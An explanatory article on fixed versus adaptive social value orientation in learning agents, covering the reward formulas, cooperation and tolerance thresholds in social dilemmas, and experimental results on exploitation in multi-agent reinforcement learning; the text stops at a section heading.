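# Fixed versus adaptive social value orientation in learning agents

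## What is a social value orientation, and how is one built into a learning agent?

Social value orientation (SVO) is how much a person or an artificial agent values others' outcomes relative to its own. The idea comes from social psychology, where researchers use it to explain why people in the same situation treat strangers differently. Computer scientists borrowed it because learning agents that share an environment and pursue only their own rewards often reach a result that is bad for all of them. Agents that count some of the others' reward as their own can sometimes avoid this.

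The designer then has to decide whether that share should change. With a fixed weight, the agent gives every partner the same consideration, whatever the partner does. With an adaptive weight, the agent estimates how much its partner cares and raises or lowers its own consideration in response. The fixed version is simpler, but a selfish partner may exploit it. An adaptive agent can withdraw its consideration from such a partner if it judges the partner correctly.

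### Learning agents and mixed-motive games

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program, called the agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. It then adjusts its policy, the rule that maps its observations to actions, to collect more reward over time. In the standard version, the reward comes directly from the environment and reflects only the agent's own outcomes, so another agent's loss affects what it learns only if that loss affects its own reward.

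Social value orientation hardly matters in games like Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss, or Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which all the players share a score. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) studies mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

The best-known small example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The usual payoffs are listed below, with the agent's first and its partner's second.

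| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs T, R, P and S. T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S is the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector (0). Defecting earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector, so a selfish agent defects whatever it expects its partner to do. Two selfish agents therefore get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. A social dilemma is a game like this one, where each player gains by defecting but everyone is worse off if all defect than if all cooperate.

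### How psychologists measure it

*Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced the Slider Measure, which is the standard instrument today. A person makes six choices about dividing money between herself and someone else. For each choice, she marks the point she likes best on a line between two divisions. The lines connect four divisions: 50 for herself and 100 for the other (altruistic), 85 each (prosocial), 100 and 50 (individualistic), and 85 and 15 (competitive). The last column below shows how much she gives up for each extra point the other person receives.

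| Item | End with less for the other (self, other) | End with more for the other (self, other) | Cost to self per point given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 15 | 85, 85 | 0 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | −0.43 (she gains too) |
| 3 | 85, 85 | 50, 100 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 85, 15 | 50, 100 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 1 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 0.43 |

To score the answers, the researcher averages what she gave herself and what she gave the other, subtracts 50 from each average, and takes an angle:

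SVO angle = arctan[(average to other − 50) / (average to self − 50)]

Suppose she gives the other person a point whenever that means giving up less than one point of her own, and otherwise keeps her points. She then chooses the generous end of items 1, 2, 4 and 6 and the other end of items 3 and 5. Her averages are 84.2 for herself and 75.8 for the other person, and her angle is 37.09°.

Murphy and colleagues sort the angles into four types. Altruists score above 57.15°, prosocials between 22.45° and 57.15°, individualists between −12.04° and 22.45°, and competitors below −12.04°. The boundaries are midpoints between ideal types. For example, a perfectly consistent individualist scores at most 7.82° and a perfectly consistent prosocial at least 37.09°, so the boundary between them is 22.45°. The scale's construction also limits scores to between −16.26° and 61.39°.

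The measure is stable. Of 46 people who took it twice, a week apart, 89% fell in the same category both times, and the two sets of angles correlated at 0.915. Across the measures that Murphy and colleagues compared, about 59% of people were prosocial and 35% individualist. The mix varies between samples. In *Future of nature, our future*, a survey study of environmental attitudes, 77% of the Polish participants and 83% of the Swedish ones were prosocial. When 100 people took the test and then played a single anonymous prisoner's dilemma, angle and cooperation correlated at 0.239. A more prosocial orientation evidently makes people more likely to cooperate, but it leaves most of the variation between them unexplained.

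### Four ways to write it into a reward

A designer gives an agent an orientation by training it on a mixture of its own reward and its partner's. Researchers write this mixture in several ways, which are all equivalent for two players.

The most transparent is a weight d, between 0 and 1:

weighted reward = (1 − d) × own reward + d × partner's reward

An agent with d = 0 is selfish, one with d = 0.5 weights both players' rewards equally, and one with d = 1 weights only its partner's. Salahshour and Couzin (2025) use this form in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) start from the same form in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, but they put their coefficient on the agent's own reward, so 1 means selfish. Coefficients are therefore not always directly comparable across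 papers.

The attitude form leaves the agent's own reward whole and adds a multiple of the partner's:

weighted reward = own reward + a × partner's reward

In *A Minimally Constrained Environment for the Study of Cooperation*, Damer and Gini (2008) let the attitude *a* range from −1, for a hostile agent that will accept a loss to hurt its opponent, through 0, for an indifferent agent, to 1, for a highly cooperative one. The weight *d* cannot represent hostility because it cannot go below 0. Psychologists call *a* the welfare tradeoff ratio, and Qi, Vul and Powell (2025) argue in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios* that it is fundamentally the same thing as SVO.

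A designer with a larger group may prefer to put a weight w on the group's average reward:

weighted reward = (1 − w) × own reward + w × group average

*The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (2022) sets this weight to 0 for selfish individuals, 0.5 for mixed ones and 1 for altruistic ones, and takes the average over each individual's neighbourhood.

Finally there is the angle θ, which stays closest to the psychology:

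weighted reward = cos θ × own reward + sin θ × others' average reward

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, and Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, train agents with a social value orientation expressed as an angle. At 0° the agent is selfish, at 45° it weighs its own and others' rewards equally, and at 90° it ignores its own reward.

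Which outcome the agent prefers depends only on the ratio between the two coefficients. That ratio is d/(1 − d) in the weight form, a in the attitude form, and sin θ / cos θ, or tan θ, in the angle form. So

a = d/(1 − d) = tan θ, and going back, d = a/(1 + a).

With a group weight w, the agent's own reward appears twice, once alone and once inside the group average. For two players, (1 − w) × own + w × (own + partner)/2 simplifies to (1 − w/2) × own + (w/2) × partner, so d = w/2. Even full weight on the group (w = 1) therefore gives only equal concern for self and partner. If the designer leaves the agent itself out of the average, d = w.

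A weight of d = 3/7 (about 0.43) is equivalent to an attitude of 0.75, a group weight of 6/7, and an angle of 36.9°, whose cosine is 0.8 and sine 0.6. If the agent cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and its partner defects, the agent gets 0 and the partner gets 5. The weight form then gives 3/7 × 5 = 2.14, and the group form gives 6/7 of the average payoff of 2.5, also 2.14. The attitude form gives 0.75 × 5 = 3.75, and the angle form gives 0.6 × 5 = 3. The other columns are calculated the same way.

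| Agent's reward | Both cooperate | Only agent cooperates | Only agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Weight d = 3/7 | 3 | 2.14 | 2.86 | 1 |
| Group weight w = 6/7 | 3 | 2.14 | 2.86 | 1 |
| Attitude a = 0.75 | 5.25 | 3.75 | 5 | 1.75 |
| Angle θ = 36.9° | 4.2 | 3 | 4 | 1.4 |

Cooperating is the better choice in all four versions, whatever the other agent does. In the weight form, it earns 3 against a cooperator, where defecting earns 2.86, and 2.14 against a defector, where defecting earns 1. The attitude row is 1.75 times the weight row and the angle row is 1.4 times the weight row, and multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which action is better. Scale can still matter in training, since the size of the reward affects how large an update many algorithms make at each step. It matters more once the weight on the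 other agent's reward changes. In the attitude form, raising a from 0 to 1 increases the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, although the game itself hasn't changed, while in the weight form that reward stays at 3.

The conversions work for the formulas but not for scores on the Slider Measure. A person with attitude a will pay any price below a, so her answers change only when a crosses one of the six prices in the Slider table. Qi and colleagues show that her score therefore rises in steps. Everyone with an attitude between 0.43 and 1 scores 37.09°, although the tangent formula would spread them from 23° to 45°. Everyone between 0 and 0.41 scores 7.82°, the most common score that Murphy and colleagues found, and counts as an individualist. A designer who copies a human Slider score into the cosine formula will not reproduce that person's preferences exactly.

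A linear mixture also doesn't account for a preference for equality. An agent with d = 0.5 is indifferent between 3 points each and 6 for one player and none for the other, but many people are not. Using extra items on the Slider Measure, Murphy and colleagues found that 54% of 79 consistently prosocial people were closer to minimising inequality than to maximising the joint total. Wei and colleagues therefore add a second parameter for fairness. At one extreme of this parameter, the agent's utility follows the linear formula, and at the other it approaches the smaller of the two rewards.

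### The reward-angle penalty

The first SVO agents from McKee's group worked differently. In the 2020 paper, McKee and colleagues compute a reward angle from what actually happened, the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. They then give the agent a target angle and fine it for missing the target:

reward to learn from = own reward − k × |target angle − observed reward angle|

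The strength k has to be found by experiment, and the paper settles on 0.2 in one of its two games and 0.1 in the other. The paper writes k as w, but it is unrelated to the group weight.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with a 45° target receives no fine for mutual cooperation or mutual defection, because both produce an angle of exactly 45°. If only one player defects, the angle is 0° or 90°, and the fine is 0.785k with angles in radians. Facing a defector, the agent earns 1 by defecting and −0.785k by cooperating, so it defects however large k is. Facing a cooperator, it earns 3 by cooperating and 5 − 0.785k by defecting, so it cooperates once k passes about 2.55. Above that value it is a conditional cooperator, which cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, whereas a linear agent at 45° cooperates with both.

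The penalty also does not depend on the size of the rewards, since 1 point each and 3 points each give the same angle. An agent with a target of 0° is mildly competitive rather than simply selfish, because for a given reward of its own, it does better the less its partner gets. In the linear form, an agent at 0° is indifferent to its partner. McKee, Bai and Fiske replaced the penalty with the cosine formula in 2022 but kept the name, so "SVO of 45°" means different things in the earlier and later papers.

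Some researchers use the reward angle only to describe behaviour. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) computes it from moment to moment for pedestrians and vehicles, using their speeds and distances. However, an observed angle is weak evidence about motives. For example, two selfish agents that defect on each other earn 1 each, which gives them a perfectly prosocial reward angle of 45°.

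### What the agent maximises and what it earns

Whatever the formula, the agent uses the weighted reward only to learn. Researchers judge whether its orientation helped it by its material payoff, the reward it earns in the original game. McKee and colleagues take this distinction from interdependence theory, a branch of social psychology in which people receive a "given matrix" of payoffs and act on an "effective matrix" that their own preferences have transformed. Damer and Gini's agents choose their moves by solving the modified game, then collect the payoffs of the original.

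An agent's weighted reward and its material payoff can move in opposite directions. When the agent with d = 3/7 meets a defector, cooperating raises its weighted reward from 1 to 2.14 but cuts its material payoff from 1 to 0. Because the agent learns from the weighted reward, this counts as an improvement in training. If the outcome lasts, the partner is exploiting the agent, gaining from its consideration while the agent earns less than it would by being selfish. The weight at which this becomes possible depends on the game's payoffs.

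Language models have no natural analogue of reward while they play, as Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) point out in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, so researchers describe the orientation in the prompt instead. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the Slider answers of real people and told them to act accordingly in the Centipede Game, where two players take turns either to grab the larger share of a growing pot or to pass. More prosocial answers in the prompt generally made a model less likely to grab. But when the models filled in the Slider Measure themselves, their scores shifted with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. The prompt therefore works as an instruction, and researchers cannot measure a stable d in the model.

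### Three meanings of "adaptive"

Researchers describe a weight as adaptive when it changes, but it can change on very different timescales.

An agent's social value orientation can change during an interaction. Damer and Gini's agents play the same opponent repeatedly, in a new random game each time. Each agent estimates its opponent's attitude from the opponent's moves and sets its own attitude in response. If the opponent turns selfish, the agent can stop being considerate toward it while the two are still playing.

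The learning process can also tune the weight during training. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), an overview of work at DeepMind, describes agents that learn how to share rewards. Their learning rule is derived from the "price of anarchy", which compares the welfare a group could reach through perfect coordination with what it gets when self-interested agents settle into a Nash equilibrium. If the weight stays fixed after training, the agent can't adjust it for a new partner and is no better protected than one whose designer chose the weight by hand.

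The orientation weight can also change across generations. In Salahshour and Couzin's model, individuals choose their moves by weighted reward but reproduce in proportion to material payoff. Offspring inherit the parent's weight apart from occasional random mutations, so the population's average weight changes even though each individual keeps the same weight for life.

An agent with a constant weight can still play differently with different partners. Salahshour and Couzin assume that individuals can see each other's weights and play the equilibrium of the resulting game. Under these assumptions, individuals with a constant weight cooperate with altruistic partners and defect on selfish ones in some games.

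## When does a fixed weight on others' reward let a selfish partner exploit the agent?

A fixed weight leaves an agent open to exploitation in some games and protects it in others. The outcome depends on the weight at which the agent prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and the weight at which it prefers to cooperate even with a defector, both of which can be computed from the game's payoffs.

### The two thresholds

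A weight d changes the agent's reward for only two of the four outcomes. Mutual cooperation is still worth R and mutual defection P, because both players receive the same amount. If the agent defects on a cooperator, it gets T and its partner gets S, so its weighted reward is (1 − d)T + dS. If it cooperates with a defector, its weighted reward is (1 − d)S + dT.

Suppose the partner cooperates. The agent does better by cooperating too when

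R > (1 − d)T + dS

The right-hand side equals T − d(T − S). Rearranging gives d(T − S) > T − R, and so

d > (T − R)/(T − S), the cooperation threshold.

Now suppose the partner defects. The agent still does better by cooperating when

(1 − d)S + dT > P

The left-hand side equals S + d(T − S), which gives

d > (P − S)/(T − S), the tolerance threshold.

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation threshold is 2/5 = 0.4 and the tolerance threshold is 1/5 = 0.2. These are 0.67 and 0.25 in the attitude form, or 33.7° and 14.0° as angles. An agent trained at 45° is well above both thresholds.

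An agent needs a smaller weight on its partner's reward to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator. When it cooperates with a defector, it loses 1 point (0 instead of 1) and the partner gains 4 (5 instead of 1), so it loses 0.25 points for each point the partner gains. When it cooperates with a cooperator, it loses 2 points and the partner gains 3, or 0.67 points lost for each point gained. An agent with a linear weight cooperates whenever the weight exceeds this ratio, whether or not the partner has done anything to deserve the points.

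Salahshour and Couzin derive the same two thresholds, although one line of their derivation prints the inequality for the tolerance threshold backwards. Their later definitions are correct. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) provide a separate, partial check in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*. They calculate the largest share of their own reward that players can keep, giving the rest to each other, while making cooperation the better choice whatever the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4 and the other payoffs as usual, players can keep three quarters. Giving away the remaining quarter corresponds to d = 0.25, which equals both thresholds in that game. With a third player, and each cooperator's gift split between the other two, the share they can keep falls to three fifths.

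In the standard game the same method gives 0.6, which reflects only the higher threshold. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) also measures how far players must share in the common good before the best joint outcome becomes an equilibrium, and for this game that measure depends only on the 0.4. A designer could not tell from either number that trouble starts at 0.2.

Willis and colleagues' players are also safer than an agent that puts a weight on others' reward, because a binding contract makes them share their actual rewards. If both players hand over half of their reward, a defector who gets 5 against a cooperator must give the cooperator 2.5. An agent with d = 0.5 changes only the reward it learns from, and its partner doesn't have to share anything.

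### What exploitation costs

Suppose an agent that puts a fixed weight of d = 0.5 on its partner's reward plays 100 rounds with a selfish partner. The partner earns 5 by defecting against a cooperator and 3 by cooperating, so it defects. The agent's weighted reward is then 2.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. After 100 rounds, the agent has 0 points and the partner has 500. If the agent had also been selfish, both would have defected and finished with 100 points each.

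Cooperating gives this agent the higher weighted reward whatever it expects its partner to do, so no amount of training with a defector will teach it to stop cooperating.

The table shows the totals over 100 rounds for three weights, with the agent's points first.

| Agent's weight | Against a selfish partner | Against a partner with d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100, 100 | 500, 0 |
| 0.3 | 0, 500 | 500, 0 |
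| 0.5 | 0, 500 | 300, 300 |

In the middle row, an agent with d = 0.3 lets a selfish partner exploit it and exploits a considerate one. A designer who chooses a moderate weight as a hedge therefore gets a bad outcome with both kinds of partner in this game. The agent bears the full loss from being considerate toward defectors and never reaches mutual cooperation with a partner who would have cooperated.

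The joint total still rises from 200 under mutual defection to 500, so a designer who cared only about the sum would not object. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, argue for keeping d at or below 0.5. Up to that weight, an agent gives up its own points only when its partner gains at least as many. Above it, the agent will accept a loss larger than its partner's gain. At d = 0.9, it would give up as many as 9 points for its partner to gain 1.

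In repeated play, the threat of retaliation protects a considerate agent less than a selfish one. A selfish player that stops cooperating with a defector immediately gains a point per round, and it stands to gain more if the partner starts cooperating again. An agent with d = 0.5 loses 1.5 in weighted reward for every round it punishes, and mutual cooperation gives it only 0.5 more per round than being exploited, so it needs three rounds of restored cooperation to make up for each round of punishment. *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (Bernheim and Stark, 1988) argues more generally that altruists in families are easy to exploit and have difficulty enforcing agreements, because they are so reluctant to punish betrayal.

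In *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?*, Nakao (2008) models two players who repeatedly give each other gifts and place the same weight, between 0 and 0.5, on each other's reward. If either cheats, both permanently return to their uncooperative level of giving. A higher weight makes cheating less tempting, but it also makes the punishment milder, because players who care about each other still give something at that level. The net effect depends on the cost of giving. If the cost grows with the square of the gift, a higher weight always makes cooperation easier to sustain. If it grows with the fourth power, cooperation is hardest to sustain at intermediate weights, where the players have lost much of their power to punish but still have a reason to cheat.

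### Four types of agent

Comparing an agent's weight with both thresholds gives four types, which Salahshour and Couzin call strategic personalities. The last two columns show which weights produce each type in the standard game and in a version where the reward for mutual cooperation is 4.5 instead of 3.

| Type | With a cooperator | With a defector | Weights if R = 3 | Weights if R = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
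| Unconditional defector | defects | defects | below 0.2 | below 0.1 |
| Conditional defector | defects | cooperates | 0.2 to 0.4 | none |
| Conditional cooperator | cooperates | defects | none | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Unconditional cooperator | cooperates | cooperates | above 0.4 | above 0.2 |

*Network games with heterogeneous players* (2026) sorts players similarly in a prisoner's dilemma on social networks. Conformists do what their neighbours do, rebels do the opposite, and stubborn players always cooperate or always defect. Players also feel peer pressure, so their conformity doesn't come from altruism alone.

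No weight makes an agent a conditional cooperator in the standard game. Raising R to 4.5 changes this because the cooperation threshold falls to 0.5/5 = 0.1 while the tolerance threshold stays at 0.2. Against a cooperator, an agent with d = 0.15, between the two thresholds, has a weighted reward of 4.5 for cooperating and 0.85 × 5 = 4.25 for defecting, so it cooperates. Against a defector, the values are 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it defects. Over 100 rounds, it earns 100 points against a selfish partner, as a selfish agent would, and 450 against an unconditional cooperator, who also earns 450.

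A constant weight can produce this behaviour only if T − R < P − S, or equivalently R + P > T + S. With the usual T, P and S, this means R > 4, which is also where cooperation begins to evolve in Salahshour and Couzin's simulations. Many theoretical papers use a prisoner's dilemma in which each player pays a cost c to give the other a benefit b. In that game the two thresholds are both c/(b + c), so an agent with a linear weight either always cooperates or always defects.

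A fixed weight on the logarithm of a partner's payoff can make an agent cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, which no fixed weight on the raw payoff can do in the standard game. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) have each agent maximise the logarithm of its own payoff plus *a* times the logarithm of its partner's, which penalises very low payoffs for either player. They calculate that mutual cooperation is stable when the attitude *a* is at least (log T − log R)/(log R − log S). Logarithms need positive payoffs, and adding 1 to every payoff in the standard game ensures this without changing the linear thresholds. The formula then gives 0.29. The same reasoning gives log(2/1)/log(6/2) = 0.63 as the threshold for cooperating with a defector, so any constant attitude between the two values produces a conditional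 cooperator.

This result depends on where the designer sets the zero point of the payoffs. If the designer adds 10 to every payoff instead of 1, the cooperation threshold becomes 0.55, the tolerance threshold becomes 0.31, and conditional defectors reappear. A linear weight gives the same behaviour whether the designer adds 1 or 10.

### What a constant weight needs in order to be conditional

The players in these games choose at the same time, so an agent with d = 0.15 can't wait to see what its partner does. Salahshour and Couzin instead assume that players know each other's weights and play an equilibrium. The agent therefore knows that its partner has d = 0, works out that such a partner always defects, and defects too. This result depends heavily on both parts of the assumption.

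An agent that knows nothing about its partner has to guess whether the partner will cooperate. With R = 4.5 and d = 0.15, cooperating is the better choice when the agent thinks its partner is more likely than not to cooperate. A selfish partner that passes for a considerate one therefore gets 5 and leaves the agent with 0. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) shows that when players can observe each other's preferences, stable outcomes must be efficient. When they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) adds that observability would itself evolve, since players gain by hiding or faking their preferences.

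An agent that meets the same partner repeatedly can also limit exploitation by learning from the partner's past moves. A run of defections would push its estimate of the partner's chance of cooperating below one half, and it would stop cooperating after losing a few rounds. This works for the agent with d = 0.15 and R = 4.5, but not for the agent with d = 0.5, whose choice doesn't depend on its estimate.

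The other difficulty is that when two conditional cooperators meet, the weights alone don't determine which equilibrium they will reach. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium worth 4.5 to each player, and mutual defection is one worth 1 each. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each player randomises so that the other has no reason to prefer either action. With d = 0.15 on both sides, each cooperates half the time and earns 2.63 on average. If one player aims for mutual cooperation and the other for mutual defection, the cooperator gets 0.

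Salahshour and Couzin assume that players use the mixed equilibrium where one exists, so their conditional cooperators sometimes defect against each other. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) proves that in this equilibrium, when T − R is smaller than P − S, an agent cooperates less often the more altruistic its opponent is. For a pair with d = 0.18, each player's chance of cooperating falls to 20% and average earnings fall to 1.62. Peysakhovich and Lerer leave mixed equilibria out of their analysis of a related game because learning pushes players away from them, toward one pure outcome or the other. Leaving them out seems safer for agents that learn by trial and error.

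In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton argue more broadly that assuming agents always play a Nash equilibrium of their subjective game artificially restricts the strategies they might use.

### The stag hunt: consideration that pays for itself

In a stag hunt, mutual cooperation gives a higher reward than defecting on a cooperator (R > T), so the cooperation threshold is negative. Even a selfish player will hunt the stag if it expects its partner to. Fear of hunting alone can keep a player from cooperating, and a considerate agent can benefit itself by helping its partner overcome that fear.

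Peysakhovich and Lerer give each player 2 points if both hunt and a forager 1 point whatever the other does, and they vary the payoff for hunting alone. If that payoff is −2, a selfish player hunts only if it thinks there is at least a 75% chance that its partner will. An agent with d = 0.5 also counts its partner's loss when the partner hunts alone, so it hunts once it puts that chance at 37.5%. If both players start with an estimate of 50%, two selfish players forage, and each round confirms their caution. A considerate agent hunts, which raises its partner's estimate. Once that estimate passes 75%, the pair can settle on hunting, and the agent's own earnings rise from 1 point a round to 2.

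It can also go wrong, because the agent loses 2 points a round while it waits and its own confidence falls. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that raising either player's weight enlarges the set of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting, and that once either weight is high enough, every starting belief short of complete certainty does so. With these payoffs, however, that takes d = 1, so the agent must ignore its own reward. In their simulations with two learners, making one considerate worked almost as well as making both considerate. With five players, a considerate player at the centre of a star-shaped network greatly improved the group's chances, but one in a fully connected network had little influence.

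Peysakhovich and Lerer found a similar split in games on a small grid. In Harvest, where players do better by letting plants mature, a single considerate agent helped, because its partner could easily stumble on mature plants and learn to wait. In a grid version of the stag hunt, a considerate agent hardly helped. The stag chases the nearest player, who usually touches it alone, takes the penalty and learns to stay away. They also warn that the agent does better to be selfish if its partner can't learn to hunt.

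### The snowdrift game: a weight at the edge

In the snowdrift game, also called chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Salahshour and Couzin use T = 5, S = 1 and P = 0 and vary R. With R = 3, the tolerance threshold is −0.25, so even a selfish player cooperates with a partner it knows will defect, because it gets 1 point instead of 0. The cooperation threshold is 0.5.

If two selfish players use the mixed equilibrium, each cooperates a third of the time and earns 1.67 on average. An agent with d = 0.6 always cooperates. A selfish partner that knows this exploits the agent by always defecting, so the agent earns 1 and the partner earns 5.

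An agent with d = 0.4 does far better. In the mixed equilibrium, each player cooperates with the probability that makes the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and a more considerate agent is indifferent only if its partner cooperates more. The selfish partner now cooperates 87% of the time and still earns 1.67, while the agent earns 3.8. Consideration therefore benefits the agent up to the threshold but harms it just beyond. In Salahshour and Couzin's simulations, the population gathers at the threshold, where agents are only marginally unconditional cooperators.

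The advantage below the threshold comes from the mixed equilibrium. When Salahshour and Couzin have individuals play a pure equilibrium instead, the population evolves into conditional defectors, and one member of each pair cooperates while the other defects.

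## What happened when agents with fixed weights were trained and tested?

In most experiments, groups with more considerate members earned more in total, but the most considerate members earned less than the rest of their group. Researchers have trained agents with fixed weights alongside copies of themselves, in mixed populations, and in pairs, and have assigned social value orientations to language models. They have rarely tested a considerate agent with a partner that had learned to exploit it.

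### Uniform and mixed populations

In 2020, McKee and colleagues trained agents in two grid games, each played by groups of five for 1,000 steps. Players earn 1 point for each apple they collect. In HarvestPatch, a picked apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby, so a patch never recovers once someone takes its last apple. In Cleanup, apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough. Pollution keeps building up, and a player who removes it has to leave the orchard and earns nothing for doing so. Players in both games can also fire a beam that takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the user.

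Each population had 30 agents, and each episode used five of them, chosen at random. The agents learned with the reward-angle penalty, so their angles are targets for how the group should split its reward. For each game, McKee and colleagues trained twelve uniform populations, four each at 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, drawing the members' angles from a bell curve with a mean between 15° and 75°. The table gives the average total reward and a measure of equality, which is 1 if everyone earns the same and 0 if one agent gets everything.

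| Population | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
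| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Selfish agents learned to stop shooting each other but never learned to spare the last apples or to clean. The 45° populations did little better, and they earned almost nothing in Cleanup. This may be partly because McKee and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by testing populations of pure altruists.

Uniformly altruistic populations earned a lot but shared it unequally. Each agent's penalty was smallest when the others had all the reward, and five such agents can't all have this at once. Most agents ended up helping, while a few specialised in eating the apples. McKee and colleagues therefore compared median returns, which stay low if a few agents take everything. The median was 27.8 for mixed populations and 15.8 for uniform ones in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 and 4.2 respectively in Cleanup.

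They conclude that diversity produces more capable and less specialised agents. The evidence for this is weaker than the medians suggest, because the best mixed populations had a mean of 75° and there was no uniform population at 75° to compare them with. The gain in Cleanup could come from avoiding the extreme of 90°. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of angles went with higher medians in HarvestPatch when the mean was also high, but there was no such significant effect in Cleanup.

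McKee and colleagues also followed one successful mixed population in each game over 100 episodes. Its social value orientation angles had a mean of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°. Agents with higher angles removed more pollution and were more likely to go to the river while they could still see apples. In HarvestPatch, they ate the last apple in a patch less often and kept further away from other players, which spread the harvest across patches.

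The companions of considerate agents got more of the benefit. An agent's observed reward angle rose with its target, by about 1.5° per degree in HarvestPatch and 2.1° in Cleanup. A higher reward angle means that the others earn more relative to the agent. At 75°, they earn 3.7 times as much on average. This inequality isn't necessarily exploitation, since a considerate agent with a small share of a rich harvest may still earn more than it would in a group where nobody cleans. To test for exploitation, McKee and colleagues would have had to replace one considerate agent with a selfish one and compare what each earned in the same position.

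### A selfish newcomer among considerate agents

Madhushani and colleagues came closer to such a test in 2023, although their aim was to find out whether mixed orientations produce varied behaviour and whether training with varied partners helps an agent cope with strangers. Their two-player games take place on a map with green tokens for cooperation and red ones for defection. When one player fires a beam at the other, both receive payoffs that depend on the mix of tokens each is holding. The games are a prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), a stag hunt and a game of chicken.

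Four agents were trained together at fixed angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, using the cosine formula. Half of the episodes were self-play and half were against the other agents. Four selfish agents trained in the same way ended up with similar mixes of tokens. The agents with different angles behaved differently in all three games, and those with higher angles collected a larger share of green tokens. Behavior also varied with angle in a five-player mushroom game. Agents with low angles ate red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, and even orange ones, which take 0.1 points from the eater and destroy red mushrooms. Agents with high angles ate more of the kinds that reward other players.

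Madhushani and colleagues then froze these agents, so that they could no longer learn, and trained a selfish newcomer against them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the newcomer learned to defect against everyone. The thresholds from the previous section predict this. The agents at 60° and 75° are above both thresholds and always cooperate, while those at −15° and 0° always defect, so nothing the newcomer did would change how any of them treated it.

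In the stag hunt, where even a selfish player does best by cooperating with a cooperator, the newcomer learned to cooperate with cooperators and mostly to defect against defectors. In chicken, it learned to cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators.

Finally, they tested the newcomers on unfamiliar partners, including players who retaliate. In each scenario, the worst agent scores 0 and the best scores 1. The scores below are averages over scenarios.

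| Game | Newcomer trained with mixed-SVO agents | Newcomer trained with selfish agents | Ordinary selfish agent | Agent trained on the test itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.988 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.958 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 | 1.000 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 | 0.900 |

Training with mixed-SVO agents clearly helped only in the stag hunt, and the advantage there was small. In the prisoner's dilemma, the newcomer did slightly worse than an ordinary selfish agent. It had never met a partner that cooperates at first and then retaliates, so it had no reason to learn restraint. Considerate agents with fixed weights can therefore also be poor training partners, because they reward defection every time.

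### What familiar partners hide

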